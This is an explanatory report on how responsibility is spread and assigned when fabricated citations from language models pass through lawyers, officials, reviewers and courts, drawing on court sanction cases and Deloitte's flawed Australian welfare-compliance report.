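# Diffusion of responsibility for errors in AI-assisted policy, legal and medical work

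## What is diffusion of responsibility, and how are professional errors normally corrected?

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less responsible, or is held less responsible, when several people could have acted or share the outcome. Social psychologists introduced the term in the 1960s to explain why witnesses to an emergency may fail to call for help. Researchers have since applied it to organisations, where one decision can pass through many offices, and more recently to work with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lawyers, officials and doctors now use these systems to draft documents and look up evidence, and an error in the output may pass several people who could each have stopped it.

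In an invented but ordinary case, an analyst at a health agency is drafting guidance on how often nurses should visit patients at home after hip surgery. The analyst asks a language model for studies showing that fewer visits are safe. The model gives six references with authors, journals and years, but the sixth study does not exist. The analyst pastes all six into the draft, a manager skims it, and the agency publishes it. A local health service then relies on the guidance when it halves its visits.

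The sixth reference is a fabricated citation, a kind of error that engineers call hallucination. It is convincing because the model builds it from the same material as a true one. A language model learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text, and it can reproduce the form of a citation even when it has retained little about the particular paper. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned a nonexistent article, attributed to a real journal, with some authors' names and half the title taken from genuine publications. The model did better with heavily cited papers, which presumably appear more often in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model's rate of false output after its first stage of training is at least roughly twice its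 error rate on the simpler task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

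How often models invent references depends on the model and on whether it can search the web. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to fill in a missing reference in 69 biomedical passages. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. When a model, old or new, cited a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly in only 51.7% of cases. In the other cases, it usually kept the first author and made up the rest.

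Search reduces the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined ten search-equipped systems, since superseded, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They found that 3–13% of the web addresses the systems cited had probably never existed. When three models could check their own links with a small program, the share of dead links fell below 1%, although a working link does not prove that the page supports the claim. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that fabricated citations are correctly formatted, fit their context and are almost impossible to tell from real ones without looking them up, so a quick read is unlikely to catch them.

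### Who is in the chain

The agency's mistake involves seven parties, counting the patient.

| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that trained the model | Error rates in tests; complaints from users | Training, built-in search, readiness to decline |
| Vendor: the firm that sells a drafting tool built on the model | How customers use the tool | Warnings and automatic reference checks |
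| Deployer: the health agency | Its own procedures; the finished guidance | Who may use the tool, and which checks precede publication |
| Professional user: the analyst | The question, the model's answer and the draft | Whether to look up each reference |
| Reviewer: the manager | The draft, usually without the exchange behind it | Whether the draft goes forward |
| Regulator: the body that oversees AI products or the profession | Complaints and incidents, mostly afterwards | Rules, inspections and penalties |
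| Person affected: the patient | Fewer visits; seldom the guidance or its sources | Little beforehand; a complaint or lawsuit later |

Knowledge and authority belong to different parties here. The developer may know better than anyone how often its model invents references, but it would not normally see this one. The manager has the authority to stop the draft but may not know that a model supplied part of it.

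Long chains of this sort existed before language models. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe one for automated driving that runs from the driver through the carmaker and its software suppliers to the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. They add that bureaucracies and corporations can produce the same difficulty by themselves. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that responsibility for advice from language models is likewise "dispersed and blurred" among designers, providers, regulators and the user. Their paper is an opinion piece from within an AI company and doesn't measure the effect. Whether their claim holds also depends on which kind of responsibility is meant.

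### Five senses of "responsible"

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if their conduct helped to bring it about. This is the weakest sense of responsibility, and moral blame requires more. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff gives the example of a guest who knocks over a valuable vase. The guest caused the breakage but is not to blame if a running child pushed them into the vase, because they had no control, or if the owner had just put the vase behind a door, because they didn't know it was there and had no reason to know.

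Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what one did or signed, whether or not one is at fault. Duff observes that if I drive into your parked car, you may fairly expect an explanation from me before you decide whether to blame me. I owe you that explanation even if it clears me of blame, for example because the steering failed despite careful maintenance.

Duff calls the next stage liability, meaning liability to blame or to criminal conviction. In civil law, liability means the legal duty to pay for or otherwise remedy a harm. This duty can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. From here on, this report uses the word in its civil sense.

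All of these concern something that has already happened. Responsibility can also concern what someone has to do in the future. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and a patient is responsible for taking them correctly. After an error, the forward-looking duty is to prevent a repeat.

In the case of the hip-surgery guidance, these responsibilities can fall on almost entirely different parties. Everyone from the developer to the local health service contributed causally. Blame falls most naturally on the analyst, who had a duty to verify, meaning a professional's obligation to check material before signing, filing or acting on it, whatever tool produced it. The analyst would be less to blame if the agency had assured its staff that the tool checked its own sources, and the manager's share of the blame depends on whether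 reviewing a draft was supposed to include checking its references. The agency must answer to the public because its name is on the cover. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat this duty of public bodies to explain themselves as a form of responsibility in its own right. If a patient falls because nobody visited and then sues, the most likely defendant is the local health service, which owed the patient care but never used the model. The duty to prevent a repeat belongs to those who can change the process, such as the agency's head of publications or the vendor. This need not take much work, since the link checker that Rao and colleagues built is 83 lines of code.

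So "nobody is responsible" may be true in one sense and false in the others. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, although no one meets the usual conditions of control and knowledge. Philosophers who write about such gaps usually mean responsibility in the sense of blame.

### From bystanders to many hands

The psychological idea goes back to Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They were responding to the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had supposedly watched without calling the police. Later researchers have disputed that account. Darley and Latané suspected that the neighbours failed to act partly because there were so many of them. Each witness carries only a share of the pressure to help and of any blame for not helping, and a witness who cannot see the others may assume that one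 of them has already acted.

To test this, they put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out how others were reacting. Then one of the other speakers, whose voice was in fact a recording, seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. They varied how many other people each participant believed were listening. Of those who thought they were alone with the victim, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four. Response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds respectively. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 people), but the differences were too large to be easily explained by chance. Participants who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim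 was all right, which suggests they were not indifferent. Those in the larger groups also said that the other listeners had not affected their behaviour.

A victim cares whether anyone helps. If each of *n* listeners independently helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Applied to the percentages above, this formula from the paper gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. By the end of the seizure, the extra people had roughly made up for each person's greater reluctance, but help came later in larger groups. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped in about half of the cases, while the calculated chance that any of five listeners had helped was zero.

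Later research confirmed the effect on individuals but found limits to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less when the situation looked dangerous. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or to help in 90.9% of them, and the odds of this rose with each additional bystander.

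A fabricated citation is more like the intercom case than the street fight, because it doesn't look like an emergency and a reader usually cannot tell what earlier readers checked. By the same arithmetic, an error survives five readers about 16% of the time if each has a 31% chance of catching it, and 77% of the time if each relies on the others and the chance drops to 5%. These figures assume that the readers fail independently, which they will not do if they share an automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. The comparison is only an analogy, since experiments on strangers in an emergency cannot establish how colleagues treat a draft.

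A related idea in political theory is the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) gave this name to the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a decision in modern government, when so many officials contribute to it in different ways. The problem arises after a decision, when others try to assign responsibility fairly, whereas diffusion of responsibility is mainly about how people feel and act beforehand. The two can reinforce each other, because someone who expects no one to trace an error has less reason to look for it.

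Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that describing a failure more narrowly often makes it possible to identify individuals who are responsible. Perhaps no one person is responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, nobody may be responsible for "a bad policy on home visits", but one analyst did not look up reference six and one manager did not ask whether anyone had. Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because an organisation can do more harm than its members could reasonably answer for individually.

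### The correction cycle

Professions have always expected some errors, and they correct them in five steps, which together make up a correction cycle: someone finds the error, traces it to a source, answers for it, repairs the damage and learns from it. The order of the steps matters. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for skipping the second step. The commission wrote that information "was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, which left later reformers unsure which offices to redesign.

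In law, opposing counsel finds many of the errors, since they have every reason to look up the cases in a brief and tell the judge if one cannot be found. The court can demand an explanation from the lawyer who signed the brief, and may impose a penalty or refer the matter to the profession's disciplinary body. A corrected filing may fix the error, but an error that has made its way into a judgment may require an appeal to a higher court. Other lawyers can then learn from published rulings to avoid the same mistake.

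Policy work has no equivalent of opposing counsel. Academics, journalists and rival parties criticise only what interests them, so much government writing receives no criticism from them. Public auditors can trace how an agency reached a conclusion and require it to respond, but they examine only a sample of what government does. Judicial review, in which a court decides whether an official decision was lawful, usually needs a claimant with a stake in the decision, and weak evidence does not by itself make a decision unlawful. An agency can correct its own report within hours by replacing the file, but this does not reverse what a health service has already done based on the old version.

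In medicine, the first sign of an error may be the patient's condition. Staff file an incident report, and colleagues review what happened at a case conference, often called a morbidity and mortality conference. The report and conference serve mainly to trace the error and learn from it. Patients seek compensation separately through a malpractice suit, in which they must generally show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done. The possibility that statements made at the conference could become evidence in a lawsuit can discourage candour, which is why American states generally give such reviews some legal protection.

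The cycle can begin if a reader of the hip-surgery guidance searches for the sixth study and writes to the agency. Tracing then depends on whether the analyst kept the exchange with the model, and repair depends on whether anyone tells the local health service. Learning from the error is harder than learning from a misprint. The tests by Topaz and colleagues included 50 passages from published papers where the original references were suspected fabrications. When the models fabricated a reference again, it was generally a different one. A list of known fakes would therefore catch few new ones, so the agency would have to change how it checks references.

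## Who is blamed when a court filing cites cases that do not exist?

Courts can assign blame more easily than most institutions because a lawyer signs nearly every document that reaches a judge, and signing means vouching for the contents. When a cited case turns out not to exist, the judge starts with whoever signed the filing. That usually settles who is to blame when one lawyer did all the work, but it helps less when several lawyers signed or when the penalty falls on a client who wrote nothing.

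*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. One of the passenger's lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it. At least six of the decisions it cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers handed over supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 sanction, a penalty for misconduct in litigation, on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings. The cover-up mattered more to him than the original mistake. The lawyers took a month and a half to come clean. The law firm Steptoe reports in *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers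 Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* that he would not have sanctioned them had they done so at once.

### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a document in an American federal court, or later relies on it in argument, certifies that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An invented decision is not existing law. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla repeats what a federal appeals court said two years earlier, that the rule requires lawyers at a minimum to read the cases they cite. Nobody can read a case that does not exist, so a fabricated citation nearly proves the breach by itself.

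Judges can also punish abuse of the court's process under their inherent powers, which don't depend on a rule or statute. This ordinarily requires bad faith. A lawyer who knew that fake cases were very likely and chose not to check can be found to have acted in bad faith, even without knowing that a particular case was fake. Courts differ over how much fault Rule 11 requires. Federal judges in Mississippi ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked before signing, and good faith is no defence. In New York, a federal judge who raises the matter on her own initiative must find bad faith before punishing the lawyer.

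England has no Rule 11, but its High Court reached much the same position in *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), relying on lawyers' professional duties and its own power to enforce them. The judgment covered two cases. In one, a barrister suing a London council had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had submitted 45 authorities found by his client, 18 of which were fictitious. The court held that lawyers must check citations against authoritative sources, whether they used AI themselves or relied on someone who did. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that worse cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

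A lawyer who delegates the checking of citations remains responsible for it. In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a partner who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee signed a brief containing fictitious citations and invented quotations. According to The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), he had been piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to draft and condense some of the arguments. He then gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without looking up the cases himself. When the other side complained, he attributed the errors to an oversight in the paralegal's check. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

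The judge fined the lawyer $2,500 and required him to pay it personally. His firm paid nothing, although the Delaware rule makes firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' breaches unless the circumstances are exceptional. The firm had barred unapproved tools in 2023, required experienced lawyers to review AI output from July 2025, and trained more than 200 employees. The judge saw no reason to punish it for the actions of one lawyer who had bypassed its controls.

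### Several lawyers, one false citation

Under the signature rule, each person who signs a filing bears the full duty, even if five people sign it. Lawyers do not always act accordingly, and an Illinois case shows how an error can get past more than one of them.

A Chicago jury found the city's housing authority responsible for brain injuries to children exposed to lead paint. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, asked for a new trial in a motion that cited *Mack v. Anderson*, supposedly a 2021 decision of the Illinois Supreme Court. Danielle Malaty, then a partner, got the case from ChatGPT, and Larry Mason, who led the defence, signed the brief without checking all its citations. The families' lawyers said they could not find the case, and about a month later the firm conceded an "improper" citation in a footnote. Mason told the judge that it was the only fake. According to Beecher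 Local's account of the judge's order (2025), the families' lawyers then found at least 14 more invented quotations or other misstatements of what courts had decided. Above the Law (2025) reported that the false citations ran through several of the firm's filings. HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble* points out that the families' request for sanctions also included a quotation that ChatGPT had made up.

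In December 2025, Judge Thomas Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason, the reviewer, to pay $10,000, both to the families' lawyers. Malaty, who had introduced the fake case, paid nothing because Goldberg Segalla had already fired her and Cushing thought she had suffered enough professionally. Losing her partnership probably still cost her more than the $10,000 Mason had to pay. The firm's apology had presented the matter as one lawyer's error, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*, but Cushing did not accept that division of blame.

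In federal cases, lawyers who practise in another state usually need a local lawyer to join them, and this local counsel often signs what the visiting lawyer wrote. Four judges in 2026 agreed that local counsel who sign without checking have breached their duties, but differed considerably in how they treated them.

| Federal court | Other lawyers | Local counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, January | $4,000 for the supervising lawyer | No fine; had to circulate the ruling and his new AI policy to other lawyers |
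| Kansas, February | $5,000, $3,000 and $3,000; no penalty for a fourth | $1,000 |
| Mississippi, June | $3,500 and $2,500; removal from the case; two-year ban from the court | $1,000 each; removal from the case |
| Delaware, November | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers | No sanction |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found five lawyers in breach over filings they had signed for a patent owner, but sanctioned only four, in proportion to their roles. Sandeep Seth, who had used AI without checking its output, received the largest fine and also had to report himself to the disciplinary authorities. His fine was $5,000, calculated by subtracting the other three fines, listed in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, from the $12,000 total reported in Mealey's (2026) *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors*.

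The Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, was a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and a small city. Both sides cited cases that did not exist, four in the city's filings and two in the lawyer's. The usual check by opposing counsel failed. Neither side alerted the other to the fake citations, which came to light only when the court could not find the cases.

Judge Sharion Aycock considered each of the four lawyers separately. Kathryn Williams, for the city, was a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output, and she had relied on a research tool not designed to cover Mississippi law. She stressed that her legal points were right even if the cases were not, but Aycock gave her no credit for what another judge had called "a stroke of pure luck". Kathleen Wilson, on the other side, said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock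 didn't believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed two more documents with fake citations in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

The two local lawyers did not know that anyone was using AI. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed the substance of drafts with Wilson but never looked up the citations. Mark McClinton had let Williams add his signature to earlier documents he had not read, and she did so again with these. Aycock found both careless rather than dishonest, and called the case an example of the risk of serving as a "rubberstamp". McClinton's arrangement is close to a textbook case of diffusion of responsibility. His signature meant that a second lawyer was vouching for the filing, but he was relying on Williams, who was relying on her software.

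The local lawyer in Delaware fared better. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that he received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. It is hard to see why this spared him when McClinton, who also accepted responsibility and had not seen the filings at all beforehand, lost his place in the case and had to pay $1,000. One possible explanation is that McClinton had agreed to the practice that kept him from seeing the filings. Another is that judges have wide discretion and no common scale for penalties. Aycock noted that the courts in her region had yet to adopt a uniform framework.

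In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a newly hired lawyer prepared a brief with eight fake citations. The senior lawyer supervising the work did not read the cases or warn the local counsel she asked to sign the brief. She then fired the new lawyer, and the court remarked that she had not explained why she treated the mistake as a reason for dismissal instead of a lesson. Local counsel avoided a fine because he had promptly admitted the error and taken further training (eDiscovery Today, *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer*, 2026).

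A lawyer who admits an error early can avoid sanctions entirely. In August 2026 Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves declined to sanction a patent lawyer in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*. While editing an AI draft, he had missed a page that contradicted his client's own reading of the patent. He told the other side when he found the mistake, and the parties told the court. His brief contained no invented cases, so the decision may not help a lawyer whose brief did. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports a far harsher outcome in June 2026, when a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers.

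### When the client pays

In *Flycatcher*, the heaviest penalty fell on a company that had not written the filings. A toy business had sued a group of sellers, alleging trademark infringement and trade in stolen goods. Steven Feldman, a lawyer who worked alone, represented one of the defendants, Affable Avenue. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking Judge Failla to dismiss the claims against the company.

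Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, noticed that many of the cited cases did not exist. He sent Feldman a list and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription, and asked MacMull to check his new draft. He also falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem. MacMull then told the court himself. Failla counted 14 nonexistent cases among the 60 that Feldman had cited.

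She ordered Feldman to explain. His reply appeared to be AI-written and included a quotation supposedly from *Mata*. The words came from an article about the risks of ChatGPT on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm that an Illinois judge sanctioned a few months later. In August, while waiting for his hearing, Feldman submitted another brief with another nonexistent case, although he had cited the right case in an earlier letter. Under oath, he said he had put his first brief through three rounds of checking by AI programs. He had not checked it himself because he had no time to visit a law library where he could have used the main legal databases.

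On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against it. Affable lost without any ruling on whether the accusations were true, and the court would set the damages later. Courts weigh five factors before imposing a sanction this severe: bad faith, harm to others, a pattern of misconduct, whether anyone corrected it, and the chance of a repeat. Failla found that all five weighed against Feldman and put particular weight on the pattern.

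In October Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 for the work of exposing his false citations. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Failla reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman had limited means. She rejected his objection that the work had been unnecessary, since courts depend on lawyers to report each other's false citations.

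The default judgment rests on the rule, which the US Supreme Court applied in *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), that clients must accept the consequences of what their lawyers do because lawyers act as their agents. The rule is justified because, if clients could disown their lawyers' misconduct, the other side would bear the delay and expense despite having chosen neither the lawyer nor the tool. Failla had also warned that she was considering a default, and Feldman had kept filing false citations after being told to stop.

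None of this makes Affable blameworthy, because a client usually has neither the knowledge nor the control that blame requires. People hire lawyers because they cannot check legal citations themselves, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Affable knew what Feldman was doing. Rule 11 also limits a sanction to what is needed to deter a repeat. Aycock removed the lawyers in Mississippi and gave their clients 60 days to find new ones. The same step would have stopped Feldman, with some further delay for the toy company, but Failla doesn't discuss it in the opinion.

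The result would be easier to defend if Affable could recover its loss from Feldman. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) presumes that Affable's remedy is a malpractice suit. To win, Affable would normally have to show that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result, so it would have to argue the case that the default judgment kept it from arguing. It would then have to collect from Feldman, whom Failla did not order to pay MacMull's fees in full because his means were too limited. Unless Feldman has adequate insurance, Affable may bear most of the loss even though it was innocent. The judgment was lawful, but it seems an unjust way to assign blame.

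Clients have been harmed in other cases too, though less seriously. Because of the Mississippi lawyers' errors, both sides lost their trial date and then their lawyers. In a California class action, a magistrate judge fined the lawyer who had cited invented cases only $250, but also found him inadequate to represent the class. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes how this delayed the class members' settlement.

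Sometimes the client deserves some of the blame. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York lawsuit in which a lawyer let other people file documents under his credentials, and some of those documents contained leftover AI text. The judge found that the suit had an improper purpose and made the client company and its lawyer jointly responsible for the penalty.

### Toolmakers, unrepresented litigants and judges

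Rule 11 allows judges to penalise lawyers, law firms and parties to a case, and a company that makes a research tool is normally none of these. The lawyer in Pennsylvania paid the $4,000, although the eight fake citations came from a product described in a quotation in Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". None of the judges in the cases above penalised a toolmaker. A lawyer who wanted a toolmaker to share the cost would have to sue it separately, perhaps for breach of contract or for selling a defective product.

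Courts hold the lawyer responsible, which is understandable because looking up a case takes minutes and the lawyer promised to do it. But sanctions on lawyers put no direct pressure on the companies that make the tools, which are best able to reduce the number of errors. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still gave false information 17–33% of the time. The tools may well have improved since, but a lawyer has little way of knowing by how much.

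People who represent themselves fall under Rule 11, which applies to any "unrepresented party" who signs a filing. They have no law licence to lose, often have no access to legal databases, and have more reason than most to ask a chatbot for help. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* reports that they account for half of the cases in the federal appeals courts. Judges have room to be lenient with them because what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances.

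Courts have penalized fabricated citations unevenly. In 2023, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's complaint and ordered him or her to pay the other side's costs after finding fabricated cases, according to Charlotin. Also in 2023, a Western Australian court dismissed an appeal that cited fictitious authorities but imposed no penalty. In November 2025, a Delaware magistrate had concerns about a plaintiff's use of AI but no clear proof of invented material. She required him to certify any future use of AI and warned that "this leniency will not continue" if he failed to comply, according to Ropes & Gray.

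Judges have made the same mistake as lawyers. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Neals's opinion attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them, and Wingate's order named parties who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked for an explanation, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the search chatbot Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out without the usual review.

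The chain of people in chambers is much like the one in *Leiske*, where a partner blamed a paralegal's check, but judges face different consequences. Rule 11 doesn't cover them. Under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980, anyone can complain about a federal judge to the chief judge of the regional appeals court, and a council of judges can issue a reprimand or stop assigning the judge new cases for a time. Only Congress can remove a federal judge from office, by impeachment. An appeal can overturn a bad ruling, but it doesn't penalize the judge who wrote it. Feldman had to answer questions under oath within two months of the first complaint. Neals and Wingate answered by letter after about three months, and to officials outside the case. The federal judiciary has since issued guidance, which Choe-Groves cites, that tells judges and their staff to verify AI output, but it does little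 to clarify who enforces that duty.

### What the number of cases can show

Charlotin's database is the main source on how common these cases have become. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives its total as 149 in early June 2025 and 690 on 16 December. By 17 May 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,455 cases. The legal software company Vaquill AI found 2,184 in the database as of 10 October, 1,492 of them American.

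These totals work out to an average of about three new entries a day in the second half of 2025 and five a day since then. The pace from May to October 2026 was almost the same as from December to May, so the growth no longer seems to be accelerating. Entry dates don't necessarily show when the mistakes happened, because Charlotin also adds older decisions as he learns of them.

The database includes only matters in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark, usually after finding that someone had relied on invented material. It omits fakes that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer corrected before the judge saw them. If Aycock's court had not looked for the six missing cases in Mississippi, the database would not reflect them. Some undetected fakes may spread further, since legal database providers now have to decide how to display invented authorities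 that appear in real documents.

The total also cannot give an error rate, because no court counts how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. A rising total could mean that AI users are making mistakes more often, that more people are using AI with the same error rate, or that opponents have become better at catching fakes. eDiscovery Today doubts the last explanation, because better detection should have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024 as well. That argument is weak, since few people have a reason to reread briefs from closed cases. A better estimate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations that no one had challenged.

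## Who is blamed when government advice rests on invented evidence?

In government reports, an individual seldom vouches for the sources as a lawyer does in a court filing. That personal promise makes it easy for a judge to sanction the lawyer. A consultancy or a team of officials writes a government report, a department accepts it and a minister may present it to the public, but usually only an organisation's name is on the cover. There is also no opposing counsel to look up the sources. The minister may assume that the department read the report closely, while the department may assume that the consultancy checked the footnotes as part of the work it was paid to do.

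These parties also answer to different people. A consultancy answers to its client under their contract, officials answer to their superiors, and in parliamentary systems a minister answers to parliament for the department's conduct. Readers who find an invented study have no judge to report it to, so they often tell a journalist.

### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. This IT system automates penalties for welfare recipients who miss requirements such as looking for work. The department wanted to know whether the software matched the law and the department's own policies. The subject was sensitive because an earlier automated scheme, known as robodebt, had unlawfully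 demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

Officials looked at the footnotes before they accepted the report. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025) show that on 1 July 2025 one of them sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues". Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. Whoever wrote the list had evidently tried the links, but doing so could not reveal that a book cited without a link was made up. According to Region (2025), Deloitte delivered the final version on 4 July and the department published it on 14 August.

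Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Newsday (2025) reports that he found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. His discovery was partly luck, because the invented book was attributed to someone whose work he knew.

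On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked the department about four sources that did not seem to exist under the titles given. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary and one of the department's most senior officials, passed the questions to Deloitte and demanded an answer by the end of the day (Rishniw 2025, *Urgent response requested*).

Deloitte's account of what had gone wrong changed over the next eight weeks. That afternoon it drafted a press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter the same day, it told the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist raised a more serious error. The report quoted a federal judge, "Justice Davis", from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about robodebt. The judge's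 name was Davies, and the orders contained neither those paragraphs nor the quoted words.

On 2 September Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing, that its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of the *Amato* case, and completing and formatting the citations. A language model asked to complete a partial citation may make up the missing parts.

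The same letter claimed that staff had reviewed the output in line with company policy but missed some errors. On 14 October, however, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), signed by its chief executive, conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If staff followed the policy, it was too weak and the fault lies mostly with the managers who wrote it, but more of the fault lies with the team if they ignored it.

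Deloitte and its client also disagreed about whether Deloitte had disclosed the cause of the citation errors. The department had allowed Deloitte to use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. Deloitte told Finance that it had also informed the department of the cause. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never mentioned that generative AI caused them. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

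Deloitte's refund was A$97,587.11 including tax, according to Rishniw's letter of 8 September, though some news reports round it to A$98,000. This was the final instalment under the contract and about 22% of the fee. The Finance Department later confirmed to a Senate committee that Deloitte had repaid it, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), but the Greens wanted the whole fee refunded.

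### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not change its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. This is plausible for the technical findings. Deloitte's team examined the system's code, read internal documents and interviewed people, and citing an invented law book does not change what the code does. The false citations don't refute those findings, but outsiders cannot confirm them because many footnotes refer to interview records and documents that are not public.

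The claim is weaker for the parts of the report that drew on law and research, as Deloitte's corrections show. Deloitte replaced six citations of Crawford's nonexistent book with one real chapter that she had co-written, from the same publisher and year. A tool could have garbled a genuine reference, but the page numbers don't fit that explanation. The original footnotes pointed to passages between page 45 and page 125, more than a single chapter is likely to cover, and the corrected ones gave no page numbers. Deloitte also replaced an invented 2012 article about responsibility in the social security system with a 2014 article about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, and added a second article on regulation. It seems unlikely that formatting could have turned the invented article into the real one.

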